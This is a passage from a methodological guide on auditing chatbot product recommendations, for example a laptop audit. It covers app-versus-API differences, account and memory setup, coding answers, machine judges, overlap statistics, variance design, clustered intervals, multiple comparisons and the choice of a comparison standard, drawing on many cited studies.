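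| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |

On this test, the method overshot for Gemini and moved Claude Opus further from the app. An auditor who had checked only GPT-5.4 might have concluded that it works. Consistency could improve without accuracy improving because two systems can vary equally often and still give different answers.

The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts might work better. On two benchmarks, changing the randomness settings made no significant difference in any of eight tests, and changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference in only one of eight.

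The team could not confirm that the app and the API ran identical versions of a model, so version differences may explain some of the gap. They also measured benchmark scores, not recommendations, and an auditor cannot predict from a lower score on a common-sense test which laptop brand the app will name first. For shopping questions, the app and the API may well differ more than they did on these benchmarks, because the team had turned off search and memory to make the comparison fair.

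### No fixed direction

Kirgis and colleagues compared sending prompts to the model with sending them to the product, using long conversations that might encourage delusions. They wrote 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience, and had the language model Kimi K2 play the user for 20 turns. They tested each opening message on two models by both routes, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

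For the API, the researchers chose the versions that OpenAI's documentation recommends for evaluating the chat product. Even so, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT, though the gap was smaller. A study that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated how much ChatGPT improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

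Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall behaviour. The simulated user also reacted to every reply, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. Single questions about laptops may show smaller gaps between routes. The researchers also tested one API endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model) twice within two months and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An auditor who tests the API in spring and the app in summer could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the route.

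In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the app is more cautious than the API, as its safety filters might suggest. They entered each of 100 sensitive questions and statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other topics once on the Gemini and ChatGPT websites and once through each API. People and two language models then judged which answer was more restricted. The table leaves out pairs that the judges considered equally restricted or not restricted at all.

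| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges rated the websites stricter, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the judge. The human annotators counted nine pairs in which the website was stricter and five in which the API was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also collected only one answer per route, so it has no baseline for how much answers vary between reruns. The abstract reports that the websites moderated 18% of answers, but 18% is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o rated the website stricter than the API.

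The difference in length is more convincing. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 on the website and 2,333 through the API. Length could matter more than filtering for recommendations, because a longer answer has room for more brands. But the researchers put their introductory instruction in the system prompt for the API and in the user's message on the website, which may have contributed to the difference.

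An earlier report, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* (2024), found a clearer case of missing filters. Gemini's website had safeguards for questions about elections that its API lacked. Anyone who tested only the API would have missed this platform policy.

Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, 36,000 of them through the websites. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. For all four providers, answers from the website softened criticism more often than answers from the API. In a test that presented each conflict from both sides, ChatGPT sided with the user both times more often on the website than through the API, by 24.2 percentage points. DeepSeek did so less often on the website, in 43.0% of cases compared with 82.3% through the API. Random variation between runs does not explain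 these gaps, since 15 of 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion in each of three rounds on the websites.

The ChatGPT result conflicts with the one from Stanford. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used the same kind of test on GPT-5.3 Instant and found the app slightly less sycophantic than the API, by 3 points. Klem and Peters also tested ChatGPT-5.3, but the two teams sampled different posts and may have used different dates, subscriptions or instructions. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Even a careful comparison of the app and the API may hold only for the accounts and weeks tested.

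Other studies also found gaps between the API and the product, in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly chatbots endorse pseudoscience. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models answered psychological questionnaires and appeared less hostile through the API than in the app, even though the app might be expected to have stronger safety restrictions.

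All of these studies compared overall scores or rates. A gap between students and pensioners measured on the model would be the same in the app only if the app changed both groups' results by the same amount. The auditor should test this, because the app also handles personal information differently.

### Setting up an audit of the consumer product

The Stanford controls isolate the effect of the route, but many of them don't suit an audit of the product. An auditor who wants to know what people get from ChatGPT should usually leave on the features that ordinary users leave on, and keep them the same in every condition.

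For the laptop audit, the auditor would create several new accounts and send the student, pensioner and neutral prompts from each. If all the student prompts came from one account, a peculiarity of that account would look like an effect of being a student. All accounts should have the same subscription, one that the simulated users would have in real life. The Stanford team tested ChatGPT with Enterprise accounts, which few pensioners have. Free and paid users may get different models, so a claim about both groups needs a separate test of each.

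The auditor should also keep the location fixed. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent sensitive questions from 12 places to 15 models and found substantial geographic variation in moderation. A laptop recommendation may depend even more on the country, because prices and available laptops differ. The auditor should therefore use a connection in the country the audit is about, set the language to match and report both.

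The right memory setting depends on the claim being tested. To measure the default answer, the auditor can switch memory off or use ChatGPT's temporary chats, as Kirgis and colleagues did. If the identity cue is a saved memory, memory has to be on and each simulated user needs a separate account. The auditor should check the stored entries before every run, in case the chatbot has added something from an earlier one. Several accounts should represent students and several should represent pensioners, so that differences between individual accounts aren't mistaken for differences between the two groups.

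Web search should normally stay on its default setting, because that is what shoppers use. The auditor records whether the chatbot searched and which sources it showed. If the app allows search to be turned off, a second set of runs without it can show whether a brand's lead depends on search.

Auditors should start every run in a new chat and select the model again. The Stanford software also gave each session a new browser profile and typed the prompts instead of pasting them, because one website turned long pasted text into an attached file. Auditors should send the student and pensioner prompts in random order over the same hours, so that a model update affects both groups.

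Finally, the auditor should log every run with the date and time, account, subscription, location, settings, exact prompt, the model label on the screen and the full answer with its sources. The auditor should report refusals as results and note technical failures and repeated attempts in the log. The model label may not identify the exact version, so it also helps to send the same few prompts at the beginning, middle and end of the audit. If those answers change sharply, the provider may have updated the system.

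### When a new tab is not a new user

A response can also draw on information from an earlier run that the auditor thought was finished. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) found this when they studied ten popular AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They typed "I like apples" in an assistant's chat, went to another web page and asked "Do I like apples?" Two of the ten had retained the information. Four carried information from the response beside a Google search into a separate chat window.

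The researchers then invented a wealthy young man from southern California who was interested in horse riding. They revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests one at a time, and asked a yes-or-no question about each. They also asked for three holiday activities, and counted the answer as personalised if one involved horses. They chose an unusual hobby because an assistant might suggest hiking to anyone. Afterwards they asked again in a new tab. When they had revealed the facts through searches or the chat, four assistants recalled all five traits and still personalised their answers in the new tab.

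The new tabs belonged to the same browser session and account, so the test does not show that information survives a complete reset. But two assistants stored the full chat history in the browser, where it could last beyond one session. Vekaria and colleagues therefore used a new browser profile for each experiment and, where possible, a new account. For assistants that accepted only Google or Apple accounts, the researchers reused a Google account and deleted its history, but they could not check whether the company had also deleted it from its servers.

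These results come from browser extensions, and a chatbot's own website may separate conversations better. An auditor can check this before the main audit with a version of the apple test. The auditor mentions an unusual fact in one run, such as a plan to use the laptop on a fishing boat, then asks for a recommendation in the next run without mentioning it. If the answer brings up salt water, the runs are not independent. The auditor should use a spare account for this test, because it could leave traces in the account that affect later runs.

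### Rate limits and terms of service

Testing the product is much slower than using the API. The Stanford researchers limited themselves to 150 prompts in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that pace, the laptop audit's 1,350 runs would take 27 hours, not counting pauses.

Websites may also block automated access. Lipphardt and colleagues entered all 200 of their prompts by hand after the websites rejected automated ones. For the ChatGPT half of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, research assistants had to copy 560 messages and replies. Klem and Peters collected 36,000 answers with their own program, SycoUI, which saves each finished answer and resumes after an interruption. They have published the program, and the Stanford team has released a similar tool.

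The Stanford team warns that a platform's terms of service may forbid browser automation even for research, which could cause legal or practical problems for anyone who repeats the study. An auditor should read the terms and get legal advice before starting, especially if the audit will use many accounts.

Auditors can reduce the number of automated visits by running the full set of prompts through the API and only a random sample of them in the app as well. They can then use the difference between the API and app results for that sample to correct the overall API result, just as volunteers' answers can be used to correct results from simulated users. The sample has to include every condition, because the correction for students may be wrong for pensioners.

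### What EU law offers researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers rights to data from very large services, but these rights do not yet apply to ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, after declaring at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations.

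Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of access that will follow. Under Article 40(4), officially vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or media pluralism. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofit organisations, a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads, which could help an auditor find out whether laptop makers were advertising during the test.

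The second right may be of limited use for a prompt audit. An auditor needs new answers to chosen prompts, and ChatGPT normally shows an answer only to the person who asked. It is unclear how much of this output counts as publicly accessible, or whether the right would protect someone who sends the prompts automatically.

The law may not cover every conversation either. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many people also use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The same laptop question might therefore fall clearly under the rules only when ChatGPT searches the web for an answer.

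Researchers can already request data about Google's AI Overviews, because the law treats Google Search as a very large search engine. In October 2025, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under Article 40(4), asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the AI Overview. A prompt audit could not measure this, because it records what the system shows and not what people do next.

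Auditors also need to check the data a company provides. The Stanford team cites an audit of the research data that Meta and TikTok provide under Article 40(12) as evidence that such data may not match what users see. Even an auditor with full access to OpenAI's records would have reason to send some prompts through the app and compare the responses with those records.

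## Scoring answers and separating effects from chance

The test leaves the laptop auditor with a log of up to 1,350 answers, each a few paragraphs long. To compare students with pensioners, the auditor first has to turn this text into data, such as which brands each answer names and whether it recommends them. The auditor can then work out which differences are larger than chance would produce. Mistakes in either step can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

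### From text to data

A convenient format is a table with one row for each brand in each answer. Here is an invented answer: "I'd get the Alder 14. The Birch Air is lighter but over your budget. Avoid used Cedar laptops, because their batteries wear out."

| Brand (invented) | Position | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | Recommended |
| Birch | 2 | Mentioned, not recommended |
| Cedar | 3 | Warned against |

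A program that only searched for brand names would count all three equally.

The software also has to recognise different names for the same thing, such as "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14", which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted separately. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter rules to about 37,000 answers to commercial questions. Its software put names in lower case, removed everything except letters and digits, and reduced web addresses to the main domain. It ignored names shorter than three characters, apart from known ones such as G2 and EY, and skipped terms such as "Up" and "Pro", which often aren't brand names. Varying the length limit and the list of skipped terms changed the main results by at most about one percentage point.

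Merging can also go too far. A MacBook Air and a MacBook Pro are the same brand but different laptops, so the auditor should decide in advance whether to count brands, product lines or exact models.

Jack and colleagues gave each brand one of four codes for each answer: absent, found in the web search but left out of the answer, mentioned without a recommendation, or recommended. On a set of 50 questions, GPT-5.4 mini named an average of 7.7 brands per answer and recommended 3.3, while GPT-5.5 named 16.4 and recommended 4.9. GPT-5.5 therefore named more than twice as many brands as GPT-5.4 mini but recommended only about 50% more.

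A brand's position in an answer can also mislead. A numbered top five is a ranking, but a brand may come first in a paragraph only because the model starts with the cheapest option. The auditor should record each brand's position and, separately, whether the answer presents the order as a ranking.

### Recommendations and warnings in the Podqi study

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about online shops for 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

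*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of all 6,795 answers showed a risky site. Podqi included answers with warnings in this figure. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site and just under 1% warned against one. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site, more often than Gemini or Perplexity. Ranking chatbots by mentions alone counts those warnings against ChatGPT.

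The rates also depended on the questions. Podqi got a risky site in 16% of answers to questions about regional websites and international shipping. If the rate for all other questions were 5%, an audit with 20% of its questions on those topics would report an overall rate of about 7%, and one with 80% would report about 14%, for the same chatbots. The choice of brands also matters, since risky links were about half as common for well-known brands. Reporting a separate rate for each type of question avoids this problem, and an auditor who knows how often shoppers ask each type can weight the rates accordingly.

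Podqi's business benefits from a high figure, so its definition of "risky" matters. It covered shops that impersonate a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits, but also abandoned web addresses, which become dangerous only if a scammer takes them over. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the study's two rounds. The drop would show that the chatbots improved only if both rounds used the same mix of questions, brands and chatbots.

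### Answers that recommend nothing

Some answers contain no recommendation because the chatbot refuses, says it doesn't know or asks for more detail, such as what a laptop is for. Dropping these answers can change the result. In *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tested six AI services with questions about itself. Claude was accurate on 98% of the questions it answered, almost the same as ChatGPT. But Claude gave no answer to 46.3% of the questions, so it was accurate on only 52.6% of all questions, the lowest of the six, compared with 71.6% for ChatGPT.

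Dropping refusals can also create a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot recommends a brand in 40 of 100 runs for students and 40 of 100 for pensioners, but refuses to answer 20 of the pensioners' prompts and none of the students'. Excluding the refusals raises the pensioners' rate to 50%, while the students' rate stays at 40%. Both rates are 40% if all runs are counted, and the difference in refusals can be reported separately.

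Refusals, clarifying questions and answers that name no brand should each have their own code. A page that failed to load needs no code, because the chatbot never produced an answer.

### Checking machine judges against people

Auditors usually use a language model to code answers when there are thousands of them. Jack and colleagues used two models as judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and counted a brand as recommended only if both agreed. This rule avoids many false positives, but the judges often disagreed. Their lists of recommended brands for the same answer had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.65 to 0.67.

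The disagreement affects other measurements. The paraphrase study by Jack and colleagues used the same two judges and found a rerun baseline of 0.50 to 0.61. Some of the apparent variation between reruns may come from the judges, because a brand drops out of the count whenever either judge misses it. Having the judges code some answers twice would show how much their inconsistency contributes.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of how appropriate language learners' replies are. When the same model rated the replies five times with the same instructions, agreement was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But average ratings ranged from 2.41 to 2.97 depending on the model and from 2.47 to 3.04 depending on the instructions, differences that repeating a single setup would never reveal.

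*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem in real data. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error (the typical size of the random error).

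Adding judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. As Messing points out, telling which judge is right requires outside evidence, such as human labels. *Introducing HALC* (2025) tested 100 versions of a coding prompt against trained human coders, using two small models and 50 repetitions. The more accurate prompts also gave more consistent results, so testing a judge's instructions against human codes can improve both accuracy and consistency. Jack and colleagues report no comparison with human coders in their persona study, so their judges could all be making the same mistake.

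For the laptop audit, two people could independently code 100 random answers from each group and then compare their codes with the judge's. The comparison should be separate for students and pensioners. If the chatbot recommends a brand to half of each group, but the judge recognises 95% of the recommendations to students and only 80% of those to pensioners, the measured rates will be 47.5% and 40%. Neither the coders nor the judge should see the identity cue, and the auditor should remove phrases such as "as a retired teacher" from the answers before coding.

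### How much identical prompts should overlap

When answers are lists of brands, Jaccard similarity can measure how alike two lists are. Two lists of five that share three brands contain seven different brands, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The measure ignores order, so a top five and the same top five in reverse have a similarity of 1.

Two answers to the same prompt usually score below 1 because chatbots choose partly by chance. Suppose each brand has the same probability *p* of appearing in an answer, independently of the other brands and of earlier answers. The probability that two answers both include a particular brand is *p*². The probability that at least one of them does is 2*p* − *p*². The expected similarity is the ratio of the two:

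*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version for ecology, where the lists record which islands two bird species live on. When a chatbot refuses twice, both lists are empty and their similarity is 0/0, which is undefined. Chung and colleagues replace 0/0 with the value expected by chance. An auditor can use another rule but should state it.

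The expected similarity is 0.33 when *p* is 50% and 0.67 when *p* is 80%. ChatGPT's average of 0.178 for repeated shopping questions corresponds to a *p* of about 30%. A chatbot with completely stable preferences could therefore give very different lists each time. For this reason, the similarity between lists for different personas should be compared with the similarity between reruns of the same prompt, rather than with 1.

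Some brands are more likely to appear than others, so auditors should measure the baseline instead of calculating it, and do so under the same conditions as the comparison. Search Engine Journal's *62% Of AI Brand Recommendations Vanish After One Buyer Question* reports on a study by Clovion, a company that sells monitoring of brands in AI answers. Clovion asked chatbots for software recommendations and then asked a second question in the same conversation. Repeating the first question kept 90% of the recommended brands, while adding a detail such as "for a small team" kept only 28%. But the first list was still in the conversation when the question was repeated, which probably made it easier for the chatbot to give the same list again. Repeating the question in a new conversation would give a fairer baseline for comparing separate users.

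Chance variation can also grow as a conversation gets longer. Jack and colleagues had a language model play a buyer in four-turn conversations and repeated each conversation 15 times. Across repeats, the similarity of the websites the chatbot consulted fell from 0.387 in the first turn to 0.093 in the fourth. Almost any difference in the fourth turn would therefore look like an effect of the persona if the baseline came from single questions.

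### Ten simulated buyers

Jack and colleagues used the overlap between lists to measure how much recommendations depend on who is asking. Their employer, Unusual, is a brand-visibility company, and they conclude that brands need separate content for different types of buyer. Overlap doesn't show whether different buyers should get different recommendations.

The study put an introduction beginning "I'm a" before each question to present one of ten personas, including a small-business owner in London and a finance manager in Germany. GPT-5.4 mini answered eight questions for every persona, at low and at high reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four of them. The study ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

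To find the overlap for one persona, the researchers split its ten runs in half and compared the brands recommended in each half. To compare two personas, they combined all ten runs for each.

| Model and reasoning effort | Same persona | Different personas | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.19) |
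| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.26) |

The overlap was lower between personas in all three settings. However, one column compares pools of five runs and the other compares pools of ten. A brand that appears in 20% of answers has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. If every brand appeared this often, the formula would give an overlap of 0.51 for five-run pools and 0.81 for ten-run pools. The larger pools would then make the personas look more alike, so the study would understate the persona's effect.

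But the assumption that all brands are equally likely does not fit the data. In the paraphrase study, single answers from GPT-5.4 mini at low effort had an overlap of 0.50. If all brands were equally likely, each would appear in two thirds of those answers, and five-run pools would have an overlap of about 0.99. That is far above the other study's 0.467, although the two studies used different prompts.

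A mix of a few common brands and many rare ones would fit better. Each extra run then adds rare names that are probably missing from the other pool. Suppose two brands appear in every answer, two appear in half of them, and thirty more appear in 2% each. The expected overlap is about 0.57 between single answers, 0.46 between five-run pools and 0.37 between ten-run pools. The drop of 0.09 from five runs to ten occurs without any change of persona and is most of the 0.12 found for GPT-5.4 mini at low effort. The difference in pool size could therefore also exaggerate the effect of the persona.

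This exaggeration has a limit. If the answers come from the same distribution, doubling the size of the pools can reduce an expected overlap of *J* only to about *J* / (2 − *J*). For the two GPT settings, the limits are about 0.30 and 0.34, so pool size alone could in principle explain the whole drop. For Claude, the limit is 0.27 and the observed overlap was 0.22, which suggests that the persona had at least some effect, although this figure is based on only four questions.

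Jack and colleagues could settle this without new runs by comparing five-run halves from different personas. They should compare each pair of personas separately, because some personas get much more stable answers than others. The overlap between two halves from the same persona was 0.65 for a US e-commerce operator but only 0.27 for the German finance manager.

The study reports that up to 75% of recommended mid-sized brands change with the persona, compared with 20% to 29% for market leaders. These figures are 1 minus the overlap between the brands recommended to different personas. Some of the 75% would have changed even if the same persona had asked again, but the study has no same-persona baseline for mid-sized brands to show how much.

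Two other checks roughly indicate how precise the results are. Counting a brand when either judge, rather than both, recognised a recommendation shifted the overlaps by 0.03 to 0.04. Changing "I'm a" to "Acting as a", or omitting the prefix, shifted them by up to 0.04 in a small test. These shifts are too small to explain a difference of 0.12, but large enough to matter when comparing 0.12 with 0.16.

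### More wordings or more runs?

Auditors with a limited budget have to choose between more requests, more wordings and more runs. Suppose an audit uses *T* requests, *W* wordings of each request and *R* runs of each wording. The variance of the average result is

request variance / *T* + wording variance / (*T* × *W*) + run variance / (*T* × *W* × *R*)

The request variance measures how much results differ between requests, the wording variance how much they differ between wordings of one request, and the run variance how much they differ between repeats of one prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum. The formula assumes that the requests and wordings are random samples of those the auditor wants to describe and that the runs are independent.

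For the laptop request alone, the request variance drops out. Suppose the wording variance is 0.04, the run variance is 0.16, and the auditor can make 100 runs. These variances fit a brand that appears in about 28% of answers overall, with the rate for a given wording typically 20 points above or below that average.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.04 + 0.0016 | 0.20 |
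| 20 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.002 + 0.0016 | 0.06 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 0.0004 + 0.0016 | 0.045 |

Repeating one wording gives a precise estimate for that wording but little information about how the brand does when people ask in their own words. Even with a million runs of that wording, the standard error of the estimate across wordings could not fall below 0.20.

The design with 100 wordings has the smallest error, but with only one run per wording, the auditor cannot tell whether two answers differ because of the wording or by chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt can overestimate the effect of prompts for this reason. The auditor can separate the effect of wording from chance by running at least some of the wordings two or three times.

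If the auditor wants to describe shopping advice in general, the request variance also matters. Suppose it is 0.05. Twenty wordings of the laptop request, run five times each, would give a standard error of 0.23. Ten different requests, with five wordings each and two runs per wording, would also take 100 runs but would give a standard error of 0.09.

Measurements from other fields also show that repetition adds little precision. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model solved a problem in all five runs or in none. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Recommendations vary more from run to run than these solutions did, so repeats are more useful in an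 audit, but they can't make up for having too few distinct requests.

To compare students and pensioners, the auditor can use the same formula with the difference between the groups in place of the rate. If both groups get the same wordings, any effect a wording has on both cancels out, which usually reduces the wording variance. The run variance roughly doubles, because chance affects each group separately. The auditor can estimate these variances with a small pilot before committing the budget.

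### Intervals that account for clusters

Runs of the same prompt form a *cluster* because they share the quirks of its wording. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small, so the results look more certain than they are.

In the invented laptop table, the chatbot put the brand first in 18 of 30 runs for students and 12 of 30 for pensioners, a gap of 20 percentage points. Treating all 60 runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 45 points. Treating the gaps for the three wordings (50, 0 and 10 points) as three observations instead gives an interval from −46 to 86 points. The audit supports at best a claim about those three prompts, and almost none about students and pensioners in general.

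When there are more prompts, auditors often use a *clustered bootstrap*. The computer draws prompts at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the audit did, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all runs of each drawn prompt together and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For claims about requests in general, the computer should draw whole requests with all their wordings.

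Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of ignoring clusters. Intervals that treated every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. The factor by which such an interval is too narrow is roughly

√(1 + (*R* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how similar runs of the same problem are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The typical value was 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99 for five runs. With the correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. For claims about only those 99 problems, the independent intervals were about twice too *wide*, because they treated stable differences between problems as random variation. An auditor has to decide which claim to make before choosing an interval.

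A clustered interval still needs enough clusters to be reliable. In the persona study, Jack and colleagues resampled whole prompts, but they had only four for Claude. Drawing four prompts from four with replacement can produce only 35 different combinations, and intervals based on so few clusters tend to be too narrow. The researchers warn against relying on the comparison between Claude and the GPT settings.

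### When an audit makes many comparisons

Large audits produce some striking differences by chance. If the laptop auditor compares students and pensioners on 20 brands, and the chatbot treats the groups identically, each comparison has about a 5% chance of looking statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Ten personas form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on eight questions makes 360 comparisons, and about 18 would look significant by chance.

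The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 brands, a result would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but can miss real effects. Auditors can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, as Kline and colleagues did to identify discriminating employers. Controlling this rate suits an audit that screens many brands for closer study, while the stricter correction is better when one false accusation would do serious harm.

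Both corrections need valid p-values, which are hard to calculate for overlaps between pools of answers. The auditor wants to know whether two personas' lists overlap less than reruns for one persona would. The test by Chung and colleagues does not quite fit, because it compares the overlap between two lists with what independent lists would produce. A *permutation test* is more suitable. The auditor mixes the ten answers each persona received to the same question, randomly divides the 20 answers into two groups of ten and calculates the overlap between the groups. After thousands of random divisions, the p-value is the share with an overlap at least as low as the one between the actual personas. All the pools contain ten runs, so this also avoids the mismatch in the persona study.

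A correction works only if it includes every comparison the auditor tried. An auditor who looks at 20 brands and reports only the one with the largest gap has still made 20 comparisons. The same applies to trying several scoring rules, such as counting mentions, recommendations and first places, and keeping the one with the clearest result. The laptop auditor should therefore choose one main outcome, such as how often the chatbot recommends a particular brand, before collecting the answers. If another brand shows an unexpected gap, the auditor can test it again with new wordings and new runs.

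## Deciding what the recommendations should be compared with

Suppose the laptop auditor has scored every answer correctly and finds that the chatbot puts the Alder brand first for half of the simulated students. Whether that is too often depends on how often Alder should come first, which the auditor can't determine from the answers alone. To call the result skewed, the auditor has to choose a standard to compare it with and defend that choice.

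The table compares one invented set of results, 200 answers to students, with five standards. The last column shows what share of the recommendations would have to switch brands to match each standard. This share is half the sum of the four absolute differences.

| Invented figures | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's first choices | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | |
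| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Market shares | 49% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Experts' choices for the same students | 30% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Same chatbot without an identity cue | 35% | 40% | 18% | 7% | 15% |
| Another chatbot | 52% | 29% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

The chatbot heavily favours Alder relative to equal shares, but is almost exactly fair relative to market shares. An auditor who used the experts' choices would probably report instead that it neglects Cedar.

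Equal shares make sense when every option deserves equal attention, as parties may in a neutral overview of an election. For laptops, they would require the chatbot to recommend a poor machine as often as a good one. The shares also depend on how many options the auditor lists. With six more brands on the list, Alder's fair share would drop from 25% to 10%.

An auditor can compare a chatbot's recommendations with market shares, or with vote shares for parties, to see whether it gives the leaders more prominence than they already have. But a chatbot that matches those shares still helps the leaders stay ahead, and popularity is a weak guide to what suits a particular person. Experts can judge suitability directly, though they may disagree. The auditor should have two experts make recommendations independently and report how often they agree, because a chatbot is hardly biased if it differs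 from one expert no more than the other expert does.

Comparing the recommendations with the answer to the same prompt without an identity cue shows what the cue changed, but that answer may itself be skewed. Comparing them with answers from another company's chatbot shows whether a pattern is specific to one company, although two chatbots that draw on the same websites can be skewed in the same way.

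The auditor needs a right answer for each simulated user, because totals can match even when individual recommendations are wrong. If experts would choose Alder for half the shoppers and Birch for the other half, a chatbot that swapped the two groups would match the experts' totals but give every shopper the wrong recommendation.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

In politics, voting aids can supply such answers. These websites ask people about a series of policy statements and show which parties' positions are closest to theirs. In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat profiles of fictitious voters and asked for voting advice. It used two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as the standard for judging that advice.

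According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens press release *AP warns* (2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. D66, SP, VVD and PvdD came first much less often. BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK hardly ever did, even when a profile exactly matched one of these parties' views.

Accounts of the test's size differ. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles and reports that the chatbots had to name the three best matches. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Fact check*, reported 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for 15 parties. The press release gives neither figure and omits the prompts and how the authority accessed the chatbots. The access method could matter a great deal, since AI Forensics found in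 2024 that Gemini's website had election safeguards that its API lacked. If the authority used APIs, the public might not have received some of this advice.

A 56% share for two parties shows a skew only if accurate matching would have given them less. If every party had the same number of profiles, perfect matching would put each of the 15 parties first equally often, and PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would together get 13%. Even if the chatbots recognised every profile for these two parties, another 43% of all answers would have sent people with a different party's views to one of them. This would affect about half of the profiles for the remaining 13 parties.

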